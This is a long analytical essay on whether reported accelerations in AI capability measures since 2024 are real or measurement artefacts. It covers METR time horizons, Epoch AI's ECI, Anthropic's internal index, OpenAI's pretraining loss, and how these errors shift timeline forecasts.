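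A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. Suppose the human times are right for the shortest tasks, but the overestimate grows by the same factor with each doubling of task length. The next table shows what a measured doubling time of seven months would then mean.

| Overestimate for the longest tasks | True doubling time (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| 2 times too long | 7.6 |
| 4 times too long | 8.2 |
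| 10 times too long | 9.3 |
| 100 times too long | 14.0 |

Progress would be half as fast as it seems only if a task that METR lists at eight hours took a skilled person about five minutes. Kwa's argument is therefore convincing for the long-run trend, although a tenfold error would still matter.

Kwa also says that the slope changes little whether GPT-2's time horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. This somewhat understates the effect. A line from GPT-2 straight to the 50-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, six years later, gives a doubling time of 5.7 months if GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds and 7.2 months if it was 3 seconds. The trend line also uses all the models in between, so it should move less.

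In the same note, Kwa reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's objection that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, meaning nobody has timed a skilled person completing them. If METR's staff consistently overestimated or underestimated the length of these tasks, they could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. Even the original suite had human baselines for only 6 of its 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the share was lower in the January 2026 suite. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) cites the same weakness as one reason not to take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

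A measurement artefact could more easily explain the recent acceleration than the long-run trend, because the acceleration involves far fewer doublings. According to Kwa, time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, which is 2.6 doublings, or one every 3.5 months. If the seven-month doubling time had continued, horizons would have grown by a factor of 2.4. An overestimate that grew to a factor of about 2.5 over those nine months would account for the difference. The same error spread over the whole range of task lengths would only make a true doubling time of 7.8 months look like 7 months.

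A factor of 2.5 is plausible, since it is close to ErnestScribbler's figure of 2.3 for an error as large as the typical variation between people. But the error would create a false acceleration only if it affected the longer tasks much more than the shorter ones, and in the same direction for most of them. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, as ErnestScribbler suspects, METR's times for those tasks are too short and progress has instead been faster than METR measured.

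Kwa and Cunningham are both right, because Kwa defends the long-run doubling time and Cunningham questions an estimate based on the few doublings at the top of the range.

A bound on one artefact can also understate the total distortion when there are several. Three artefacts that each inflate the newest time horizon by a factor of 1.35 would together inflate it by a factor of almost 2.5. Accurate human times would also not remove the flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

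### Choosing a method

The right method depends on the artefact. Rerunning old models is best for changes in test conditions, and comparisons with private or unexposed tasks are best for leaks. Bounding the artefact's effect is most useful when the evidence needed to correct for it doesn't exist.

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with a covariate | A measure of the artefact for every model, with some models out of step with their release dates | The covariate is accurate and is not itself a cause of progress | Can't separate the artefact from progress if both rise together; may remove real progress |
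| Rerunning old models | Access to old models and a set-up in which they can work | The new conditions are equally fair to old and new models | Contamination; models that are no longer available |
| Private tasks | Public and private tasks of the same kind | The two sets differ only in exposure | Practice on similar material; faults that outsiders can't inspect |
| Comparing gains on exposed and unexposed tasks | Results for older and newer models on both groups | Without the artefact, gains would be equal on both groups | Leaks that both generations share; leaks that also help on unexposed tasks; small effects |
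| Bounding | An estimate of the trend and a plausible range for the error | The analyst has the right idea of how the error grows | Several artefacts acting together; whether the error actually occurred |

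## Is the speed-up reported since 2024 real?

Four measures of AI progress have become steeper since 2024, though not all at the same time.

| Measure | When the slope changed | Rate before | Rate after | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, best models of any developer | September 2024 | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 2024 | Doubling in 196 days | Doubling in 89 days | 2.2 |
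| Anthropic's internal version of the ECI | October 2025 | – | – | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | Falling 0.022 a year | Falling 0.156 a year | 7.1 |

METR's 196 days covers the whole period since 2019, including the recent fast years, so 2.2 understates the change.

Much of the public argument is about whether AI now speeds up its own development. This question about causes arises only if the scores reflect a real change in capability. Even then, progress could have accelerated for reasons unrelated to AI doing research.

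### The change of slope in 2024

The most thorough test of the 2024 change is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It covers the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, which consists of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early models only, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the test. Epoch AI tested predictions because a flexible curve always fits past data well, but predicts badly if it has been fitted to noise.

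On the first three measures, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the test supports an acceleration but doesn't establish its size. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

Noise in individual ECI scores can't easily explain the difference. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval for most models. If the true score of o1-mini, the first reasoning model on the trend, were at the top of its interval and that of Claude Fable 5, the last, were at the bottom, reasoning models would still have gained 12 points a year. Putting the first non-reasoning model at the bottom of its interval and the last at the top raises the non-reasoning rate to only 9.5 points a year.

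The non-reasoning slope is less reliable than the reasoning slope because it depends heavily on GPT-4. The March 2023 version scores 126.2, but the June 2023 version scores only 121.9. If the March version's score were also 121.9, the non-reasoning rate from the first model to the last would be 8 points a year instead of 5.8, and the reasoning models' rate would be about 1.7 times as high instead of 2.4. Non-reasoning progress was also uneven, with the record score rising by less than 2 points in the 13 months to April 2024 and by 10 in the next 11 months. Either GPT-4's March score is too high, or progress began to speed up some months before the first reasoning models appeared.

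METR's original study suggested that horizons were doubling every three to five months from 2024. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, that estimate used only six models. METR's later revision added more models and long tasks and found a shorter doubling time. Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements again in November 2026. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article says that the update added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. It gives the doubling time on the earlier chart as four months. Continued exponential growth would mean that the faster pace has lasted, but it wouldn't show that the pace is still increasing.

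Models did worse on the new tasks that required judgement. METR's staff considered none of the new AI tests that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evidence for acceleration therefore comes mostly from work that a program can check.

Errors in the human completion times hardly change METR's long-run doubling time, as ErnestScribbler found, but that reanalysis did not test the acceleration separately.

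### Could two measures share one fault?

Lewis argues that the ECI and METR's time horizon may both have started rising faster in 2024 because of the same measurement artefact. Both combine easy older tests with hard newer ones. The easiest quarter of METR's suite is mainly single-step software actions from a set called SWAA, while most of the remaining tasks come from HCAST and need many steps. Scores begin to rise faster at about the point when models have finished the SWAA tasks.

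Tasks with many steps separate models more sharply. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate rises by 5 points on one-step tasks, but from 12% to 36% on tasks that require 20 correct steps. A steady gain in reliability can therefore look like an acceleration when models move from short tasks to long ones. Lewis thinks the ECI went through a similar change at about the same time, as newer reasoning tests were added to it.

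If so, the agreement between the two measures is much weaker evidence than it seems. Imagine that a test has a one in five chance of showing a false acceleration. Two tests with unrelated faults would both show one only once in 25 cases. If they share the fault, they both show it once in five, and the second test adds nothing. In general, *k* measures whose errors are equally large and have a correlation of *ρ* with each other are worth

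*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent measures. Three measures with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. Epoch AI's three accelerating measures cover many of the same models and concentrate on programming and mathematics, so their errors are probably far from independent.

Witkin makes a broader attack in *Against the METR graph*, published on the journalistic site Transformer. He objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human times come from a small, biased sample. When a reader commented there that METR had found similar trends outside its own tasks, Witkin answered that the other benchmarks had "too many correlated sources of error" to support METR's result. He said that annotators had guessed many of the human times, the tasks were just as artificial, and developers were training models for all of them. He concluded that the chart should not change anyone's estimate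 of the pace of progress.

Witkin is right that these benchmarks don't provide independent confirmation, but his conclusion is too strong. A fault distorts a trend only if it changes over time, and METR's tasks were about as artificial for the models of 2023 as for those of 2025. Training for the tests did change, because developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning on checkable tasks in those years. The change in training could explain part of the acceleration, although such training also teaches models useful skills.

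Lewis's explanation is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI's conclusions held when it repeated its analysis with only record-setting models, with only the main numbered releases from three developers, and with two daily series, one of which prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress. But all of these checks used the same tests, so they could not reveal a fault in how the tests fit together.

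WeirdML V2 is a better check because it is a single test with no boundary between an old part and a new one. It showed no acceleration, as Lewis's account would predict. Epoch AI's alternative explanation is that WeirdML V2 allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained models for. WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change of slope reliably. The result fits both accounts, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

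A rough bound suggests that the steeper slopes of the newer tests explain only part of the ECI's change. Lewis estimates that they are 1.5 times as steep, but this figure rises to about 2 without a penalty that pulls the tests' slopes together. If 2 is correct, the index overstates gains on the newer tests by a third, and 14 points a year would become 10.5, still well above 6. This bound doesn't cover the shift towards skills at which reasoning models excel, which may matter more.

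The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in task difficulty doesn't support the view that the speed-up is an artefact. The flat stretch should have made horizons grow quickly at first and then more slowly, but growth in METR's estimates sped up. The horizon doubled about every 174 days from the first GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled every 97 days, or every 115 if Opus 4.6's horizon was 8 hours instead of 12.

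The 2024 acceleration in scores is well established for programming and mathematics, but its size is uncertain, and a factor somewhat below two is quite possible.

### Anthropic's models since October 2025

The second reported acceleration is at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked with the company's data, and a week later METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). One of its main pieces of evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. From all the evidence, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and says that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

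METR repeated the AECI analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and with certain models left out. Almost every version showed progress at about twice the old rate, according to a podcast on the report by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. These checks make it unlikely that a single odd model or benchmark produced the result.

It is unclear whether the trend became steeper or jumped once. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Mythos, a large Anthropic model, came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After accounting for that gain, he estimated that the new rate was only 1.4 times the old. Similarly, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit the data well.

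On METR's chart, the AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before that. A developer that kept gaining 15 points a year and added a single jump of 14 would also rise by 29 points in the year of the jump. That year's gain therefore can't distinguish a lasting speed-up from a single jump, although the two predict very different gains for the next year. Ord's estimate of 1.4 lies outside the interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which shows how much the result depends on the kind of curve fitted. Such an interval accounts for scatter around the chosen lines but not for the possibility that those lines are the wrong choice.

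A jump from a larger training run would be a real gain in capability, not a measurement artefact, but it would be a mistake to extrapolate it as if it were a rate of progress.

Public data show a milder change. A straight line through the record-setting Claude models in Epoch AI's data rises by 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. A second line, from there to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises by 19 points a year, 1.4 times as fast. The later period has six models, each uncertain by a few points, so this ratio is compatible with both Ord's figure and METR's.

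Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. This comparison cancels out any fault that raises every developer's new scores equally. The speed-up would therefore look smaller if the tests had begun to inflate all new models' scores, but also if the whole industry had sped up. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined this using public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but says he came away convinced.

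Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the AECI was just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR confirms that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that critics already questioned METR's independence because it relies on Anthropic's cooperation. The redacted evidence may well be stronger than the AECI, but outsiders can't use it to check for artefacts.

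### Unreleased models and the date axis

METR's result also depends on models the public can't use. Haiku 5.5's technical documentation had put Anthropic's acceleration at 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz says in his newsletter, thezvi, that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and that its rate was otherwise unchanged.

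Adding unreleased models can change a slope even if the pace of research stays the same. In the next example, a developer finishes a model every six months, each 7 points better than the last, but waits a month longer each time before releasing it.

| Model | End of training (month) | Release (month) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 | 130 |
| Second | 6 | 9 | 137 |
| Third | 12 | 16 | 144 |
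| Fourth | 18 | 23 | 151 |
| Fifth | 24 | Not released | 158 |

The developer improves by 14 points a year. When the first four models are plotted by release date, the rate appears to be only 12, because the growing delay between the end of training and release spaces them further apart. If an analyst then plots the fifth model at month 24, when its training ended, the score appears to rise by 7 points in one month. A line through all five models gives 13.9 points a year, almost exactly the true rate, but anyone looking only at the last interval would see a sharp acceleration.

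Anthropic's three newest internal models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, according to The Indian Express. If the newest would normally have come out two months later, the gain since October 2025 took 14 months by release date instead of 12, and the 1.9 figure falls to about 1.6. Mixing training dates with release dates could therefore explain the difference between 1.7 and 1.9, but not the whole acceleration. The effect may be even smaller, because dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models on METR's chart have the same dates as public ones, and took them to be other versions of the same pretrained models.

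Leaving out unreleased models can also distort the trend, because a chart of public models understates the pace of research if developers now hold their best models back for longer. Dating every model by the end of its training would avoid both errors, but developers seldom publish that date.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on the date a chart ends. The best ECI score rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 162.5 on 9 June 2026, a rate of 18 points a year, compared with 13 over the preceding year. But no model had beaten that score by 1 September, so the rate from October to September was only 13.5. Progress looks too fast if a chart ends on a new record, and too slow if it ends just before the next one. It is unclear from these data whether the best public models sped up a second time.

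### Pretraining loss

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published a measure that doesn't use benchmarks. This measure, *pretraining loss* or log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in a text, so lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest models. With natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and more than 45%.

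*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two joined lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's 13 models. The loss fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before. Many of the artefacts in other measures can't arise with pretraining loss, because nobody has to time people, choose a scaffold, write an answer key or decide whether a model cheated, and OpenAI measures all the models on the same private text.

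The factor of seven is misleading about the earlier years, when the loss did not fall steadily. At 0.022 a year, it would have fallen by roughly 0.08 between 2022 and early 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Nearly all the improvement therefore came at the start, and the loss then stayed about level for years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The sharp fall since February follows this standstill, so it may partly be a recovery.

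*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, treats a one-time catch-up as the default explanation for the speed-up. It recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI applied that research together with a backlog of computing power, the loss would fall quickly for a while without any lasting rise in the speed of research.

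The measure itself may also have artefacts. OpenAI changed its *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same text into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. A loss of 0.91 would become 0.96 even if the model hadn't changed. The switch would have hidden progress around 2024 and made the later acceleration look larger. It would not explain the fall since February unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

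OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out text is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The text also comes from OpenAI's own code. If much of it is recent, newer models have an advantage because they have seen more code that uses the same libraries and habits, even if they have never seen the text itself. A comparison on several kinds of text from different years would show how much this advantage matters.

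Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but has reservations about using it to set limits on AI development, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which produces much of what models can do. Developers could also game loss, and a limit based on it would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

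Because of the missing stage, the loss data also neither confirm nor contradict the acceleration in 2024. OpenAI's loss was nearly level when the ECI became steeper, as one would expect if the gains came from training models to reason. The loss data do provide separate evidence that OpenAI's base models have improved unusually fast in 2026.

Measurements of work inside companies also don't depend on public benchmarks, but they support different conclusions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success rate on internal research tasks of two to four hours was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such success has grown more slowly than benchmark trends imply. Public tests can also miss progress. METR observed that growth in AI's mathematics scores had not sped up much even as AI was solving famous open problems.

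### What could have caused it?

Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the change in 2024, though Epoch AI warns that several things happened within a few months: developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and users let them use more computing power on each answer. Researchers can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's later acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, with a great deal of uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. The timing gives some support to AI use as a cause, since the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. But dprkay would expect a fairly long delay between the arrival of a better model and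 its effect on later ones. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The post points out that the industry's trend steepened in 2024 because OpenAI's did, and OpenAI's models then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. Nobody attributes the first break to coding agents, because agents were not good enough in 2024. The second could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made a year earlier.

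Under this explanation, Anthropic's scores did rise faster, but for a different reason, and the company's progress should settle at its new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI research assistance is the main cause instead, the rate should keep rising as the assistants improve. METR's report mentions signs that some growth rates have recently increased further, but one year of scores after the break, with a possible jump in the middle, is too little to show whether the overall rate is still rising.

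## How much do these artefacts change forecasts?

A forecast made from a capability trend needs a starting level and a speed, and an artefact can distort either one. If a time horizon doubles at a constant rate,

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon).

Suppose the true horizon is 8 hours and doubles every 6 months. It will reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in about 26 months. If testers mistakenly measure the horizon as 12 hours, the forecast falls to about 23 months. If the analyst also estimates the doubling time as 3.8 months, the forecast falls to about 14 months. One artefact can cause both errors, because inflating only the newest horizon by a factor of 1.5 also shortens the latest estimated doubling time from 6 months to 3.8.

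The next table gives the forecast in months for three targets.

| Target | Correct forecast | Level misread | Doubling time misread | Both misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 13.9 | 10.4 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 26.3 | 22.8 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 47.8 | 44.3 | 30.3 | 28.0 |

Using the wrong level shortens every forecast by 3.5 months, the time the horizon takes to grow by a factor of 1.5. Using the wrong doubling time shortens each forecast by 37%, so the error grows from 5 months for the nearest target to more than 17 months for the furthest.

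An artefact that hides progress can distort forecasts more. If testers measured the newest horizon at only two-thirds of its true length, they would get 5.3 hours and a latest doubling time of 14.5 months. A horizon of one working month would then seem six years away.

### Fitting only recent models

Forecasters often fit a line to recent models alone, because a line through all of them would miss a real change of pace. But a short window makes an error in the slope more likely. For *n* models spaced evenly over *W* months,

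standard error of the slope ≈ √12 × scatter / (*W* × √*n*).

Halving the window usually also halves the number of models, so the margin of error grows by a factor of about 2.8. A short window also has fewer sound measurements to offset a bad one. When the newest model's measurement is inflated by the same amount, the estimated doubling time is 5.4 months from a fit to five models, 4.6 from the last three and 3.8 from the last two.

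In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) gave METR's doubling time as about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. In the copy on Redwood Research's blog, he extrapolates from a doubling time of 170 days and projects that AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years. That is 8.6 doublings, which would take 3.2 years at 135 days each and 4.9 years at 210 days. The choice of period used to estimate the doubling time therefore moves the date by 21 months on its own.

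The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, whose full title ends "Now 10x/Year", used even shorter windows after METR's January 2026 revision. The doubling time was three months for models from 2025 and four months for models from 2024 and 2025 together. It adopted 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year. If an artefact had grown during 2025 until it inflated the newest horizon by a factor of 1.5, it would be enough to make a true doubling time of 3.5 months look like 3 months.

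By the post's estimate, models in early 2028 would have time horizons of about six months if the pace held through 2027. That is 7.7 doublings from the 4 hours 49 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Models would reach six months in autumn 2027 with a doubling every three months, in mid-2028 with one every four months, and in 2030 with one every seven months, the rate in METR's original study.

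The author's best guess was that growth would slow back to the seven-month rate in 2026 or 2027, because developers could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly for much more than another year. The author still put the median time to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) at three years.

Commenters noticed that the 80% time horizons had not sped up like the 50% horizons. After o3, the 80% horizons had returned to their earlier slope, and Claude Opus 4.6 was on that trend even though its 50% horizon had jumped. One commenter relayed a friend's view that measurement noise had raised the recent 50% estimates, and another replied that some METR staff agreed. Barry's analysis a few weeks later supports this view. It found that failures on easy tasks can raise a strong model's 50% horizon and lower its 80% horizon. Plotting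 both horizons is therefore a simple way to check a forecast.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach several milestones. One is the *automated coder*, an AI so good that a leading developer would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The first version of the model estimated when this AI would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizons to the length that the forecasters thought an automated coder would need.

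Thomas Kwa warned in his January 2026 note for METR that one assumption in this model, about how growth speeds up, can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The assumption is how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes. If the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the one before, then

time for *n* doublings = *D* × (1 − *d*ⁿ) / (1 − *d*).

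Going from 8 hours to a working year takes 8 doublings. If the first takes four months and the rest take the same, the total is 32 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, it is 23 months, and if each takes 10% more, 46. In the shrinking case, the horizon grows without limit before month 40, however long a task the forecaster requires. (The real model applies the assumption to *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so the calendar dates also depend on how fast that grows.)

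Past data can hardly settle whether doubling times are shrinking or steady. After 14 months, the curve with shrinking doubling times has completed 4 doublings and the steady one 3.4, so their time horizons differ by a factor of 1.5. Several of the artefacts in METR's data could produce a difference that large. A forecaster who mistakes a growing artefact for the start of accelerating growth could move the forecast date years earlier.

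The project's forecasts have moved with METR's measurements. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5, partly because the trend was faster in METR's revised task suite. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone brings the forecast forward by six months. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's new tasks account for some of this shift, and growth in the revenue and usefulness of coding agents also pointed to earlier dates.

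By August the group relied less on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The update gives most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and points to spring 2028.

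Uplift is also hard to measure. The update treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, and cites an Anthropic staff survey with an average of 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, starting from 1.04 gives a forecast of spring 2030, and starting from 4 gives autumn 2027. Constant exaggeration by staff would hardly affect the measured growth of a high uplift, but exaggeration that increased as the models became more impressive would distort it, just as a growing error would distort the trend on a benchmark.

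Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue, gave almost the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs to all three. The group says it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views.

### The November 2026 update

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a more advanced milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*, when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers without AI. All the authors now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's previous median was about 2030, according to Zvi Mowshowitz.

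METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, with about 80% of the increase due to AI, which implies that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Three months earlier, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive forecast.

The group then estimated the date in several ways.

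| Method | Main evidence | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending AI's improvement in research judgement | Recent pace of progress | July to September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point | ECI and estimates of uplift | July to December 2027 |
| Extending levels of automation at Anthropic | Anthropic's records of who does the work | Late 2027 |
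| Extending self-reported uplift | Staff surveys | Mid-2028 |

The first three depend on benchmark trends and the last two do not. Without benchmarks, the forecast would therefore move later by perhaps half a year to a year, but it would still be well before Lifland's previous median.

The 1.7 is less certain than it looks in the table. METR's plausible range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be 1.24 at the low end and 2.6 at the high end. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that METR got speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to attribute to AI. Outsiders can't check much of METR's other evidence because of the redactions, and Mother Jones quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the debate urgently needs more and better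 concrete evidence.

Methods that don't use benchmarks also have weaknesses. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic calculates that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, but some of the underlying ratings come from Claude. If newer versions of Claude rate such work more generously, the calculated increase is steeper than the real one.

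Mowshowitz thinks shorter forecasts are right but that some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He asks why a few points on Anthropic's chart should change anyone's forecast so much when the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. The criticism is fair, though a forecaster may reasonably trust an outside investigation more than a company's own account.

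### OpenAI's records of real research tasks

Records of what AI does at work offer a check on forecasts based on benchmarks. In November, OpenAI reported how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Drawing METR's S-shaped curve through these rates gives a rough time horizon, if every task in one group is treated as taking 2.8 hours and every task in the other as taking 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. For comparison, METR's June estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours. OpenAI's agents did much worse at real work than the benchmark would suggest, but their horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's, which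 doubles every 131 days, or 4.3 months.

Researchers may also have changed what they ask agents to do. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that the figures don't isolate changes in capability. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run but 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. OpenAI's September report had found that the use of agents for monitoring and technical help was growing especially fast. Such a shift towards easier work raises the average success rate even if the agents stay the same.

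The shift probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If those two kinds of work were the only ones, monitoring's share would have to grow by 43 percentage points to add 23 points to the success rate. The September report also found that researchers were handing over longer and more ambitious tasks, which would lower the success rate.

### Naam's case against the benchmark trends

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses these records to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks overstate both how capable AI is and how fast it is improving. He estimates that AI's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Assuming that every five ECI points double the horizon, he calculates that the models' scores imply horizons 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. By his estimate, the *AI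 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the trends predict, so the gap is widening.

If the artefacts distorted only the measured level of capability and not its growth rate, they would shift forecasts by a fixed amount of time. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close such a gap, so his argument depends mainly on the growth rate.

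METR's tasks are self-contained, while a request inside OpenAI may require knowledge of a huge codebase and of what colleagues are doing. Kwa says that time horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, so a 33-fold gap between two kinds of work is not unusual. The gap is a strong reason not to read METR's horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over, but a weaker objection to forecasts that already allow for it. Kokotajlo's automated coder requires an 80% horizon of a working year on METR's scale, which is about 60 hours of real work when divided by 33.

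Some of the gap may come from how testers assign lengths to tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, an updated version of METR's original study, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed people who had relevant expertise but didn't know the particular project. Naam says a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's lengths describe its own specialists, this could reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about 3. However, OpenAI used estimates of how long a person would need and did not time anyone. The horizon implied by the benchmark is also an estimate, and an error of three ECI points would change it by a factor of 1.5.

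The two sources also define success differently. METR uses programs to grade the finished product. OpenAI's November figures count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention, and in the September report more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Counting those assisted successes would more than double the success rate for those tasks, although some of the agents would have failed without help. However, the rate could also overstate what agents achieve, since TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

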